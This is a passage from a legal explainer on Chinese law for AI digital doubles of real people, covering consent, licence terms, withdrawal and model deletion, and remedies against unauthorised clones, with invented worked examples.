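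A judge might still be reluctant to let one relative veto a private memorial. In *AI 复活的诉求机制、伦理困境与价值指引*, the philosopher Huang Jinquan lists emotional connection, preserving memories and commercial profit among the reasons people want such avatars. A widow who listens to her husband's voice at home has a much better case than one who rents his face to an insurance company. But Huang also warns of emotional dependence, and the husband's parents may sincerely think the avatar is harming her.

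The safest course for the company is to get written agreement from the spouse, every adult child and both parents, and to publish nothing if any of them refuses. For children under eighteen, it should ask their guardian, who may be the widow. It also has to check the source material, because years of messages between the husband and his brother contain the brother's personal information too.

Even if the whole family agrees, the widow may not be able to share the avatar with her ten-year-old daughter. 中国之声 reports that the draft's ban on virtual intimate relationships for minors includes virtual relatives. The Interim Measures already forbid AI companions that play a minor's relative, according to 段 and colleagues. A recorded tribute that doesn't respond to her would probably be allowed.

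The husband could have prevented much of this dispute by leaving written instructions. Under Article 49, arrangements that a person made while alive expressly take precedence. Article 994 does not mention them, but his parents would find it hard to call an avatar unauthorised if he had permitted it in writing. An elderly actor who expects offers after death should therefore record which uses are acceptable and who may approve new ones.

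### Performers whose agencies sign for them

Some performers now sign agreements specifically for digital doubles, which limit AI performances and commercial use, according to Sun Tianjiao (2026) in Legal Daily's *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题*. Many brands have only an ordinary endorsement contract, and Huang Chunlin warns that they cannot assume it lets them make, train, copy and operate a digital version of the performer. They need permission for the performer's portrait, voice and stage image, and for any recognisable name or stage name.

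This makes commercial as well as legal sense. If a singer agrees to two days of filming, the brand has to pay her again for a third. With a clone of her, the brand could make a new advertisement every day. She is unlikely to have included that in her fee unless the contract mentioned it.

Many livestream hosts belong to a multi-channel network (MCN), a company that manages online performers and negotiates with brands for them. Huang writes that brands need to think carefully about how to obtain the performer's separate consent when an MCN is involved, but does not say whether the MCN can give it on the performer's behalf.

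A brand could argue that an agency can consent on a performer's behalf. The Civil Code generally allows people to act through agents, and performers hire agencies so that they don't have to deal with every brand themselves. The argument is plausible if the performer has signed a power of attorney that names the brand, describes the clone and has the data notice attached. But by then the performer has read and signed nearly everything the brand would have asked for directly.

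Most agency contracts are much vaguer. A host may have signed one in 2019 that gave the MCN "all commercial rights" in their image, but that could not have been informed consent to a voice model nobody had yet proposed. The MCN's interests may also conflict with the host's, because it earns a commission and may prefer a clone to a host who can renegotiate. If the MCN wants to build the clone itself, it would be signing for both sides, which the Civil Code forbids an agent to do unless the person it represents agrees.

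An MCN with clear authority can probably license a host's likeness, but the host should personally sign the data consent. If the MCN won't let the brand send the host a one-page notice, the brand should ask why before it pays.

Voice actors have the same problem with the studios that hire them. Sun reports that in March 2026 more than 20 voice actors at a well-known Chinese dubbing company jointly objected to AI copies of their voices, and several well-known colleagues followed. They said that nobody could collect their voices for AI training or synthesis without authorisation. A developer that buys recordings of these actors from a studio can hardly claim that they implicitly agreed. Yin's case had already shown that a company cannot consent for an actor just because it owns the recordings.

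### Employees whose employer wants a clone

According to Huang, brands copy shop livestream hosts and other employees, among others, partly to save the cost of filming them. An employer that wants to clone a sales host might ask for consent, or it might try to rely on the PIPL's ground for personnel management instead.

That ground covers processing that is necessary for managing staff under lawfully adopted workplace rules and lawfully signed collective contracts. The employer's best argument is that appearing on video is the host's job, so deciding how the video is made is part of managing that job. This argument is at least possible if the staff discussed a rule on digital hosts and the company adopted it properly.

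Personnel management is a weak ground for copying a livestream host's face without consent. The company needs a host's bank details to pay wages, but it can run a livestream without a digital copy of the host's face. The copy could also stay in use after the host resigns, when there is no longer an employee to manage. Many hosts sign cooperation agreements instead of employment contracts, so the personnel ground may not apply to them at all.

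Even if the argument succeeded, it would solve only the data problem. The employer would still need the host's consent to use the portrait, so the dispute would then be about whether the host was free to refuse.

European data protection regulators are generally sceptical of consent from employees, because people rarely feel able to refuse their boss. The PIPL has no such presumption and requires only that consent be voluntary. An employer can fairly argue that adults often agree to unusual work for extra money, and that a host might be glad to let a clone take the night shift. The host might reply that the manager asked in front of the team, a month before contracts came up for renewal, and that the clone was obviously going to reduce the number of human hosts.

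Both accounts could be true of the same company, so a judge would have to look at how it asked for consent. Consent is more convincing if the employer offered a separate fee, gave the host time to take advice, kept the request out of the first-day paperwork, and promised to stop using the clone when the host leaves. The best evidence would be a colleague who refused and still has the same shifts and pay.

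## Setting the scope of a licence and handling withdrawal

A person who licenses their digital likeness gives two permissions, which end in different ways. The likeness licence is a contract and can run for a fixed term, but the person can withdraw consent to the use of their face and voice data at any time, without giving a reason. A company that has paid to use a digital copy for twelve months may therefore have to switch it off in the fifth month. A contract cannot reliably remove that risk, but it can set out who bears the cost.

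### How the Civil Code treats likeness licences

Article 993 allows people to license their name, portrait and similar attributes, unless the law or the nature of the right prevents it. They cannot sell the right itself, because Article 992 forbids anyone to give up or transfer a personality right. If an actor "assigns all portrait rights" to a brand, the assignment has no effect. A judge might treat it as a licence instead, but would then have to work out what the licence covers and how long it lasts.

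Under Article 1021, if the parties disagree about what a term on the use of a portrait means, the judge must choose the reading that favours the depicted person. This goes further than the Code's rule on standard forms, which applies only against whoever supplied the form. An actor benefits from Article 1021 even if the actor's own agent wrote the clause.

Suppose an actress agreed in 2023 that a brand could use her image "in digital media". The brand says this covers a clone, while she says it covers only photographs and clips. Both readings are possible, so hers should prevail. Her case would be weaker if the contract said "including AI-generated video".

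Under Article 1022, either side can end a licence with no clear term at any time by giving reasonable notice. If the term is clear, the depicted person can still end the licence early for a "justified reason", again with reasonable notice, but must compensate the other side's losses unless the person was not responsible for the cause. The brand has no matching right and must rely on ordinary contract law to end the licence early.

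The Code does not define "justified reason" or "reasonable notice". A host would probably have a justified reason if the brand used the copy to lie about a product, or if someone stole the model and used it to call the host's parents. A better offer from a competitor would probably not be enough, because a fixed term would then mean very little.

A missing end date is often worse for the brand than for the performer. If an actor sold a portrait for 500 yuan on a form with no end date, the actor can end the licence by giving notice, and the duty to compensate appears only in the paragraph on fixed terms. A form that grants rights "forever" is harder to judge. The buyer would argue that "forever" is a clear term, and the actor would reply that a licence with no end is in effect a transfer.

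These articles refer to portraits. Article 1023 extends the rules on licensing portraits to names "and the like", and the rules on protecting portraits to voice, but it does not expressly mention voice licences. A judge would have little reason to apply different rules to an avatar's face and voice.

### What the licence has to settle

A licence for a digital copy covers performances that the person will never give, so it needs more detail than an ordinary endorsement contract. Huang Chunlin calls vague scope one of the most common and most expensive risks in these projects. He advises retailers to specify the rights, territory, channels, term, products and commercial settings. He also advises them to specify whether the brand may retrain the copy or generate new content, who owns the results, and what happens to old material and model parameters when the licence ends.

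Suppose Rosehip Cosmetics, the fictional brand from the earlier notice, wants an actor called Lin to sell lipstick as a livestream avatar. Its licence could settle the main points like this:

| Point | What Rosehip and Lin agree |
|---|---|
| Rights | One digital copy of Lin's face and voice, under his stage name |
| Products | Rosehip lipsticks only |
| Channel and territory | Livestreams on Rosehip's own Douyin channel, for viewers in mainland China |
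| Term | 1 January to 31 December 2027, with no automatic renewal |
| New speech | Product descriptions and answers to viewers' questions about lipstick |
| Scripts | Lin approves each sales script within two working days, and silence means no |
| Retraining | Only to correct faults or move the copy to new software, never for a general model |
| Fee | 20,000 yuan a month, with all twelve months paid in advance |
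| Ending | Rosehip deletes the model and source footage on the last day, but finished recordings may stay on the channel until 31 March 2028 |

A licence needs to define the channel as carefully as the product. Huang divides retail uses into livestreams, marketing material and customer service, and notes that dealers, marketing firms and MCNs may also use a brand's virtual human. Under these terms, Rosehip could not use its virtual copy of Lin on its refund desk or lend it to a dealer in Chengdu. It would have to ask Lin again before posting clips on TikTok for viewers abroad.

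Huang's list does not include script approval, but a performer should insist on it. The Advertising Law bars endorsers from recommending products they have not used, and a clone can recommend products the performer has never tried. Lin may not count as the endorser of words he never spoke, but he should not rely on that.

Nobody can approve every sentence if software composes the avatar's answers during a live broadcast. Lin could instead approve a list of product facts and forbidden subjects, and require Rosehip to keep logs and to stop the avatar when he reports a problem. If he wants to approve every word, Rosehip should use fixed scripts.

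A total ban on retraining can cause problems. If Rosehip's software supplier closes, for example, Rosehip may have to retrain the copy on another system, and Lin may prefer that to an avatar whose lips no longer match its speech. He has much less reason to let a supplier train a general voice model on his recordings, because the supplier could keep that model after his contract ends and use it for other customers.

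The licence should also say who owns the copyright in the avatar and its broadcasts. Rosehip can reasonably ask to own both, but Yin's case showed that ownership would not let it keep using Lin's likeness afterwards.

### How someone withdraws data consent

Article 15 of the PIPL lets people withdraw consent to the processing of their personal information and requires the company to give them a convenient way to do so. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if Lin withdraws in May, Rosehip's broadcast of his avatar in March is still lawful.

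Under Article 16, a company may not refuse to provide a product or service because someone withdrew consent to the use of their information, unless the product or service requires that information. This rule suits an avatar app better than a performer's contract. If a customer withdraws consent for the app to use her selfies to improve its general model, the app must still let her use the avatar she made. If she withdraws consent for all uses of her face, the app can stop producing the avatar, because it cannot draw her face without the data.

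Article 16 gives Lin little help because he is supplying a performance to Rosehip, not buying a service from it. The article does not require Rosehip to keep paying for a copy it can no longer use.

Article 47 requires a company to delete personal information when the person withdraws consent, without waiting for a separate request. The same duty applies when the company has achieved its purpose or the retention period has ended. The company may keep the information if a law or administrative regulation sets a longer retention period or if deletion is technically difficult, but it must then stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures.

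The Draft Measures appear stricter. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), a company could not retain the information in any form after withdrawal. 段 and colleagues mention the duty to cancel the virtual human, but not the exception where the parties have agreed otherwise. If Digital Policy Alert's summary is accurate, the ban on retention conflicts with the exceptions in Article 47. The statute should prevail, but it would be risky for a company to rely on that without asking the CAC.

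### Whether a contract can hold someone who withdraws

Article 15 has no exception for people who promised not to withdraw consent. This is a problem for brands that try to prevent withdrawal in the simplest way, with a clause making consent irrevocable for the licence term. They have a fair commercial reason to want that clause, since they pay for filming and training before they sell anything.

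The Supreme People's Court has already dealt with a similar clause in its 2021 interpretation on facial recognition. If a standard form gives a company irrevocable, indefinite or freely transferable rights over a person's face data, that person can have the term declared invalid. The rule applies only to standard forms and facial recognition, so it does not cover a film star's negotiated contract, though the star could still rely on Article 15.

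A brand could instead rely on the PIPL's contract ground, so that Lin would have no consent to withdraw. That ground is strongest when the contract is specifically for a digital copy, but relying on it is still risky because of the rules on separate consent.

A brand that asked for consent also cannot easily claim later that it didn't need it. If it gave Lin a consent form that said he could withdraw, a judge is unlikely to be persuaded by that claim in May.

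Because the draft includes the words "unless otherwise agreed", Rosehip could also ask Lin to agree now that it may keep the avatar if he withdraws consent. As Digital Policy Alert describes the draft, however, the exception applies to cancelling the figure, not to deleting the data. An avatar with Lin's face and voice would be very hard to run without data about either. The exception makes more sense for a character such as a cartoon fox that Lin animated through motion capture. Rosehip could delete the records of his movements and hire somebody else to move the fox.

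Huang recognises the tension between a stable licence and the right to withdraw, and does not claim that a contract can remove it. He suggests that the parties agree, within legal limits, on the term, the consequences of withdrawal, how the company will delete data and take the avatar offline, and what it may do with old material. This is the most workable of the four approaches because the avatar stops after withdrawal, leaving the parties to argue mainly about money.

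Even then, it is unclear how much money a company can claim. The PIPL gives people a right to withdraw consent but does not guarantee that withdrawing will cost them nothing. Under Article 1022, a performer who ends a fixed-term licence early must pay compensation in some cases, and it would be odd if the performer could avoid this by calling the decision a withdrawal of data consent. But someone who would owe ten times the fee is not really free to withdraw.

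Chinese courts do not appear to have settled what a performer owes after withdrawing consent. It seems defensible to require the performer to return the fee for unused months and cover part of the brand's actual costs, but not to impose a penalty designed to deter the performer from withdrawing. Paying the fee monthly would reduce the problem, because the brand would never have more than a few weeks' fee to recover.

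The contract should also state that withdrawing data consent ends the likeness licence. Otherwise the licence may continue, and Rosehip could owe Lin 20,000 yuan a month for permission to use a face it has no data to reproduce.

### What deletion means for a trained model

Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters or weights, until the model produces the right face or voice. The trained model usually does not contain footage that someone can find and erase, so what a company has to delete depends on how it made the copy.

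If the voice software works from a short clip without training a new model, deleting the clip and any numbers derived from it removes the clone, provided the supplier has no other copies.

Other systems train a small model for one person, or add a small file of personal adjustments to a general model. The company can delete that small model or file without changing the rest of the system. It should do so even if it has already deleted the footage, because the model or file can still be used to produce the person's face or voice.

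The difficult case is a general model that a supplier trained on thousands of people, including one who has withdrawn consent. The supplier could retrain the model without that person's data, but this may be very expensive. It could try "machine unlearning", methods that change a model to reduce the influence of particular training data, but it may struggle to prove that nothing remains. Or it could block requests that name the person, although the model might still be able to copy their likeness or voice.

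The supplier might argue that the weights are not personal information, because the PIPL excludes information that can no longer identify anyone and cannot be restored to a form that does. This argument is reasonable if the model cannot reproduce the actor, but it fails if a user can type his name and get his face.

If the weights do count as personal information, the supplier could invoke the exception for data that is technically difficult to delete. Article 47 would then allow it only to store and secure them. On a literal reading, one person's withdrawal could therefore stop a supplier from running a model that thousands of customers use. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by accepting a reliable block on outputs that reproduce the person's likeness or voice, but the text does not provide for any such alternative.

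A draft local standard proposed by Beijing's Public Security Bureau, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, gives more practical detail on deletion. When a virtual human goes out of service, its operator would have to delete the training data, annotations and configuration data so that nobody could recover them. It would also have to record what was deleted, when, how and by whom, then use a specialist tool to check that nothing remained. The draft's list of what must be deleted is open-ended but does not name model weights. Its separate rules on model security cover design, training and deployment, but not deletion.

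Even so, those records would be good evidence that a brand kept its promise. The draft also calls for an emergency freeze or "one-click" cut-off when something goes wrong with a deployed model. The same control could take an avatar off air when someone withdraws consent.

A brand can avoid most of the difficulty by having its supplier store each person's digital copy in a separate file and keep the source recordings out of general training. It needs to arrange this before filming starts.

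### Lin withdraws in month five

All the figures here are invented. Lin signs the licence set out above. Rosehip pays him 240,000 yuan in advance and spends another 60,000 yuan on filming him and training a dedicated model. On 31 May 2027 Lin emails to withdraw his data consent and end the licence. He has lost a film part and thinks casting directors now see him as a lipstick salesman. The licence has no term on who pays if he withdraws.

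Rosehip should take the live avatar off air the day Lin withdraws consent, because each later broadcast would use his data without his consent. Article 1022 requires reasonable notice, and the lack of it may affect what Lin owes, but it does not entitle Rosehip to keep broadcasting through June.

The January to May broadcasts were lawful when Rosehip made them, and the licence lets finished recordings stay up until March 2028. Rosehip would argue that Article 15 protects what it did before Lin withdrew. Lin would answer that Rosehip is still publishing his face if a replay is up selling lipstick in July. Lin's argument fits the PIPL better, because making information public is a form of processing and Rosehip could stop by hiding the videos. Rosehip's argument would be stronger for a finished film that Lin had acted in himself.

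Hiding a replay does not destroy every copy. Douyin cannot simply erase sales broadcasts, because the market regulator's 2021 rules on online trading require livestream platforms to keep them for at least three years. Rosehip may also need a few recordings as evidence of what it broadcast. Strictly, however, Article 47 recognises only retention periods set by laws and administrative regulations, and the 2021 rules rank lower than both. Restricting access to the copies and using them only for legal duties or a dispute would be sensible, but even that could conflict with the draft's ban on keeping data in any form.

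Rosehip and its supplier should delete Lin's model file, the source footage and any measurements taken from it, including backups, and send him a record of the deletion. Article 21 of the PIPL requires a supplier that processed the data on Rosehip's behalf to return or delete it when their contract ends. If the contract also covers other avatars, Rosehip should not wait for it to end. The service agreements that the draft would require would be a natural place to set a deletion deadline. If the supplier secretly used Lin's voice in its general model, he has a separate claim against the supplier.

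Rosehip also cannot hold the model back until Lin returns the money. Its duty to delete does not depend on payment.

Lin has probably earned 100,000 yuan for five months and should return the other 140,000. Whether he also owes compensation depends on why he left. He lost a film part, but he could have foreseen that selling lipstick might affect his image. A judge could well decide that the loss is not a justified reason, or that it is Lin's own responsibility. Rosehip would then claim its wasted costs. It had also booked 30,000 yuan of advertising for June, and was able to use 20,000 yuan's worth to promote a human host.

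| What Rosehip can reasonably claim | Calculation | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for seven unused months | 240,000 × 7/12 | 140,000 |
| Unused share of filming and training costs | 60,000 × 7/12 | 35,000 |
| Wasted advertising | 30,000 − 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | 185,000 |

Lin would keep 55,000 yuan. Rosehip might prefer to claim the profit it expected from June to December, but it would have to prove the amount and explain why a human host could not have sold the same lipstick. It also could not recover both the full profit and the filming costs, because it would have had to pay for the filming to earn that profit.

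Suppose the licence had fixed compensation at 480,000 yuan, twice the whole fee. Chinese courts can reduce an agreed sum that is excessively higher than the loss, and the Supreme People's Court's 2023 interpretation on contracts generally treats a sum more than 30% above the loss as excessive. Leaving aside the returned fee, Rosehip's loss here is 45,000 yuan, so a court could reduce a sum above 58,500 yuan. Lin could also argue that the clause interferes with his right to withdraw.

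If Lin instead leaves because Rosehip used his copy to sell slimming pills, he would have a justified reason and owe no compensation, and he could claim damages for the unlicensed advertisements. He might still have to return the fee for the unused months. If he leaves because criminals have used a stolen copy of his voice against his family, he also should not owe compensation, unless he helped them get the copy.

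### Drafting failures that lead to disputes

Rosehip's licence was fairly careful, but it left out the cost of withdrawal, which gave the parties plenty to argue about. Other terms are just as easy to leave out.

If a contract sets one fee for everything, the parties must agree on what it paid for before they can calculate a refund. For example, if the fee is "240,000 yuan for the digital human project", the actor will say that most of it paid for two difficult days in a studio, and the brand will say that it paid for a year of broadcasts.

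The licence and the data notice may set different end dates. For example, a brand may sign a two-year licence but state in the data notice that it will delete all the performer's data after one year. In month thirteen, the licence still lets the brand use the performer's face, but the brand no longer has the right to keep the data. It has to ask for new consent, and the performer can ask for more money.

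If a licence requires approval by "the artist's team", a brand may treat an assistant's thumbs-up to a script on WeChat as approval, while the performer says the assistant was only acknowledging receipt. Naming an approver and setting a deadline in the licence would prevent this dispute.

A brand may promise a performer that it will delete the model, then discover that its supplier's standard terms allow indefinite backups. The performer will complain to the brand, which may have no contractual way to make the supplier delete the backups. Huang advises brands to write the continuing validity of the depicted person's authorisation into the supply contract. The contract should also state what the supplier must do when the authorisation ends.

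An overseas brand's English contract may permit "digital adaptations" while the Chinese version permits only edited photographs. If that conflict left the meaning in doubt, Article 1021 of the Civil Code would favour the performer's reading. The Code's official English translation, the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), opens with a note that the Chinese text prevails. A bilingual licence also needs to say which version prevails, and someone should compare the two before anyone signs.

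## What happens when consent is missing

If a company clones someone without permission, that person can ask the platform to remove the clone, ask a judge for an urgent order, sue for damages and complain to a regulator. Existing laws already allow all of this. The Draft Measures would mainly add duties for companies to detect and shut down such clones, with low fines for ignoring them.

Suppose a physiotherapist called Gao posts free exercise videos. A patient tells her about a livestream in which she appears to be selling knee supports, although she has never sold anything. A merchant uploaded her videos to an avatar app, which uses another company's speech engine, and streamed the resulting copy of her on a large video platform. In the draft's terms, the merchant is the service user, the app is the service provider and the speech company is the technical supporter. Gao, the companies and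 the figures about them are invented.

### Recording the clone and notifying the platform

Gao should record the livestream before she complains, because the merchant may delete it. The recording should show the account name, the product and the time. She could also order a knee support, since the receipt or parcel may identify the seller if the account name does not. A notary or a time-stamping service can confirm when she made the recording.

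Article 1195 of the Civil Code lets her send the platform a notice containing her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. Unlike a complaint in the livestream's chat, this notice obliges the platform to forward it to the merchant and take necessary measures, such as deleting or blocking the content, based on the evidence and the type of service the platform provides.

The Code requires the platform to act promptly but sets no specific deadline, so a three-hour livestream could end before the platform acts. If the platform is too slow, it becomes jointly liable with the merchant for the additional harm. Suppose the merchant made a profit of 30,000 yuan before Gao's notice and another 50,000 yuan while the platform ignored it. If a judge measured the harm by those profits, the platform would share liability for only the 50,000 yuan.

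Under Article 1196, the merchant can respond with a declaration that it has not infringed and evidence to support it, such as a contract with a woman who happens to look like Gao. The platform must forward the declaration to Gao and tell her that she can complain to the authorities or sue. Unless the platform learns within a reasonable period that she has done either, it must lift the restrictions. Gao therefore needs to decide early whether she is willing to go to court.

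Even without notice, a platform is jointly liable under Article 1197 if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on online infringement, judges should consider factors including whether the platform recommended the content, how many people saw it, and what the platform did about repeated infringement by the same user. A platform that removes one fake Gao and then recommends the merchant's next one to 100,000 viewers will have trouble claiming it didn't know about the second.

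In one of the eight cases in the Beijing Internet Court's collection, a former employee of one of the creators of two virtual humans sold models of them on a site for 3D designs. The judges held him liable but not the site, after considering the type of service, how far the site had intervened in the content, whether it profited directly, and how well known the figures and the listings were. This was a copyright dispute, but the same factors would be relevant to a platform's responsibility for a cloned face.

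### Notifying the AI service

Removing the livestream doesn't delete the copy of Gao in the avatar app, so the merchant can open another account and use the copy again. Gao should notify the app's operator too.

An AI service might generate harmful content by itself, for example by telling a user that Gao has lost her licence to practise. Under Article 7 of the SPC Opinion, the provider is liable for the resulting harm if it receives a notice and fails to stop promptly. If a user deliberately induces the service to generate infringing content, the same article makes the user liable. After a notice, the provider must stop generating the content and block the relevant instructions, or Gao can sue it as well under Article 1195. In both cases, her notice needs the same preliminary evidence and proof of identity as a notice to a platform.

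The merchant fits the second situation. The Opinion mentions infringing prompts "and other means", which should include uploading somebody's videos.

Blocking Gao's name would achieve little, because the merchant could upload the same footage under a different name. The app would have to disable the existing copy and reject new uploads of her face. It might need to store a template of her face to recognise it, and it should ask for her separate consent first. She would probably agree, but she may dislike giving her face data to the company that helped clone her.

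She may not know which app the merchant used. China's labelling rules require AI providers to put their name or a code in the metadata of generated files, which could help if she can get the original file. A screen recording of a livestream is unlikely to contain that metadata. She can ask the platform to identify the merchant, who knows which app it was, or sue the platform and have the judge order it to do so.

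An AI provider cannot always wait for a notice before acting. The company behind the AI companion app was liable because it organised and encouraged users to copy the television presenter. If the avatar app offered "trusted physiotherapist" as a ready-made template with Gao's face, the claim against it would not depend on the merchant's prompts.

### Asking a judge for an urgent order

Article 997 of the Civil Code allows a judge to order someone to stop infringing personality rights before a trial decides the dispute. The applicant needs evidence that the other side is infringing those rights, or is about to, and that the harm will be hard to repair unless the infringement is stopped quickly.

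Article 8 of the Opinion applies this to AI. Si Yanli, the court official who presented the rule, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. According to China Youth Daily, a judge can order the user to stop and order the online platform and the AI provider to take necessary measures. This helps a victim who doesn't know who is behind an account, because the platform can carry out an order without knowing that person's real name.

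Gao's application is weaker than the one in Si's example. The merchant would argue that money can make up for a few days of unlicensed advertising. Gao would reply that patients who buy a useless knee support on the clone's advice may never trust her again, and that damages would not bring them back. Her reply is reasonable, especially if the clone is giving medical advice. If it only reads out prices, a judge might leave her to bring an ordinary lawsuit.

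The order must also be proportionate. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, told CCTV News in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that these orders matter because online infringement is cheap and fast, and a remedy after trial often comes too late. But Shen added that protection must not go beyond what is necessary, so that platforms have room to develop. An order to disable the copy of Gao would meet that standard, but an order to close the whole avatar app probably would not, unless the app did little except clone people without their consent.

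Article 997 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. Gao should send her notices when she applies, because a platform may act on a notice before a judge has read her evidence.

### Who is liable

Under Article 3 of the Opinion, a defendant normally owes damages only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it created, what its developer and provider did to prevent harm, and how well the user could foresee and control the result. Zhao reports that the court chose this approach to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.

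The exception for other statutes helps people like Gao. Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a company that harms someone by processing personal information must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. Gao would have to prove the merchant's fault if she sued only over her portrait, but the merchant would have to disprove it if she also sued over the use of her face data. This makes little difference against a merchant that deliberately copied her videos, but it could decide a claim against an app that says it did not know whose face it was processing. The app would still argue that it only followed the merchant's instructions and was not the company responsible under the PIPL.

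| Role | In Gao's case | Liability under the law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Service user | The merchant | Liable for making and using the clone |
| Service provider | The avatar app | Liable if it was at fault, which includes ignoring a proper notice |
| Technical supporter | The speech company | Liable if it was at fault, for example by training a voice on her recordings without permission |
| Platform | The video platform | Jointly liable for further harm after it ignores a notice, or for failing to act when it knew or should have known |

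These roles can overlap. A platform that also supplies the avatar tool could be liable in both capacities.

The merchant would have a weak argument after the Li case if it said that it never touched the avatar app and only paid a livestream promoter to find customers. In that case, a promoter used the cloned voice of Li, a parenting expert, to sell a shop's books. Li argued that buyers would think Li had endorsed the books, and that the company running the shop had the duty and the ability to check the videos.

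The judges agreed that the company had a duty to check. They found that it had engaged the promoter under the platform's rules, that both sought to profit from selling the same books, and that the company's account permissions let it review the videos. Because the videos used Li's face and synthetic voice so heavily, the judges found that the company should have foreseen the risk and checked whether Li had given permission, which it had not done. They held it jointly liable with the promoter and ordered it to apologise and to pay Li's economic losses and reasonable enforcement costs. They rejected Li's other claims, and neither side appealed. The court's published account does not give the amount awarded.

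Because liability is joint, Li could collect the full amount from the shop even if the promoter had disappeared. In its comments on the case, the court warns merchants that they cannot escape liability by saying they cooperated passively or took no part in making a video. A brand should therefore ask every promoter for the depicted person's written permission before a video goes out, and keep a copy.

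The speech company is more likely to avoid liability if it supplied a general tool and had no contact with the merchant. In Yin's case, the cloud platform, the reseller and the company that bought the voice product owed no damages because they were not at fault. That defence may be harder to use now, because since the ruling anyone buying a voice that sounds like a particular actor has had good reason to ask where it came from.

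### What Gao can recover

Under Article 1182, Gao can claim either her own financial loss or the merchant's gain. The Code doesn't rank the two, so she can choose the higher figure. The merchant sold 2,000 knee supports at a profit of 40 yuan each, or 80,000 yuan in total. A physiotherapist with a similar audience would have charged 30,000 yuan for the advertisement, so Gao should claim the merchant's profit.

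The merchant would argue that many buyers wanted a cheap knee support and didn't care who was selling it. If nobody can prove the loss or the gain and the parties cannot agree, the judge sets a suitable amount. The Supreme People's Court limits this amount to 500,000 yuan for online infringement of personality rights. In Yin's case, the judges considered the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the recordings. Gao can also claim reasonable costs, including those of collecting evidence and, if the judge allows it, her lawyer's fees.

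Article 1183 provides compensation for serious mental distress. Gao may struggle to show that a sales pitch for knee supports caused such distress, but Cheng, the photographer, succeeded against Sun, another group member who had turned Cheng's picture into a sexualised drawing. After Cheng had repeatedly told Sun to stop, Sun privately sent Cheng more AI pictures, which showed exposed breasts, wooden legs or a third arm. The judges held that these messages had violated Cheng's dignity even though they were private, and ordered Sun to apologise publicly and pay for the mental distress.

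Someone who only wants the clone removed does not have to prove a loss. Under Article 995, claims to stop an infringement or obtain an apology have no limitation period, whereas a claim for damages must normally be brought within three years. If the merchant refuses to apologise, the court can publish the judgment at the merchant's expense.

### What the buyers can recover

The Opinion supports punitive damages for consumers when a seller's use of AI to impersonate a celebrity amounts to fraud. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told China Youth Daily that nobody could expect all consumers to spot a fake. Gao cannot claim these damages, because they belong to the people who bought the knee supports.

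Under the Consumer Rights Protection Law, a defrauded buyer can claim a refund plus compensation of three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Three times 99 yuan is 297 yuan, so each of Gao's buyers could claim the minimum. If 2,000 people had each bought one support and all claimed, the merchant would owe a million yuan plus refunds. If only one in twenty claimed, it would owe 50,000 yuan plus 9,900 yuan in refunds.

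The buyers still have to prove fraud. The merchant might argue that the supports work well, but this argument is weak if people bought them because they thought a physiotherapist had recommended them. The merchant might also argue that Gao is not a celebrity. That argument is stronger under the Opinion's wording, but the consumer law applies to fraud in general and does not require the person copied to be famous.

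### The duties that the draft would add

Companies that provide deep-synthesis tools must already do much of what the draft would require. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require them to verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, keep logs, act against violations and provide a way to complain. The draft would extend several of these duties to merchants and add the power to cancel a virtual human itself.

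According to Ma, Articles 15, 16 and 20 would place new duties on service providers. They would have to monitor security risks, prepare emergency procedures, and combine automated checks with human review. If they discovered illegal activity, they would have to act promptly, for example by verifying the user's identity again, issuing a warning, restricting features or ending the service. If the risk was significant, they would have to suspend or end the service immediately, deregister the virtual human and eliminate its effects. They would also have to provide a convenient complaints channel and handle complaints promptly.

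Deregistration would be the most useful of these for Gao. Closing the merchant's account removes one way to broadcast the clone, but deregistering the clone should stop the merchant from using it anywhere the app supplies it. It is less clear what "eliminating the effects" would involve. The app could reasonably send viewers a correction, but it may not know who they were because they watched on another company's platform.

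The logs could help too. They might show when the merchant uploaded her videos, which would make it hard for the merchant to claim that it had hired a lookalike.

Digital Policy Alert says the monitoring duty applies to providers. In an article-by-article review of the draft, Huang Chunlin says that Article 15 also binds service users, and Li reports that users would have similar responsibilities to providers. A shop that bought one avatar might therefore need its own procedure for monitoring it and taking it off air, rather than relying on the app provider to do so.

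### Which penalties would deter anyone

| | Draft Article 24 (proposed) | PIPL Article 66 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious violations | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct | Warning, order to correct and confiscation of unlawful income |
| Refusal to correct | Suspension of services and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Fine of up to 1 million yuan |
| Serious violations | The same suspension and fine, or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences | Fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and possible closure |
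| Individuals responsible | No separate fine in Ma's summary | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 1 million yuan in serious cases |

Both of the draft's maximum fines are the highest the State Council allows. In 2021 it capped fines in departments' own rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation affects life and health or financial security and has harmful consequences.

Cloning someone without separate consent may break both the final Measures and the PIPL. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, regulators cannot fine a company twice for the same act, and if several rules apply, they must use the one with the higher fine. The low maximum fine in Article 24 should therefore not limit the penalty for a company that has also broken the PIPL.

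The merchant who cloned Gao made 80,000 yuan. If it faced the draft's ordinary maximum fine of 100,000 yuan but had only a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be 10,000 yuan, so a merchant weighing only the money would clone her again. Confiscating unlawful income under the PIPL would at least take away the profit, but only if someone could find the merchant.

The size of the fine probably matters less to small sellers than whether they can keep the money and start again. A platform can freeze their sales proceeds before they spend them, as Douyin did with some of Wen's imitators. Detention, the penalty for the man in Datong who cloned a Taiwanese politician, is also harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

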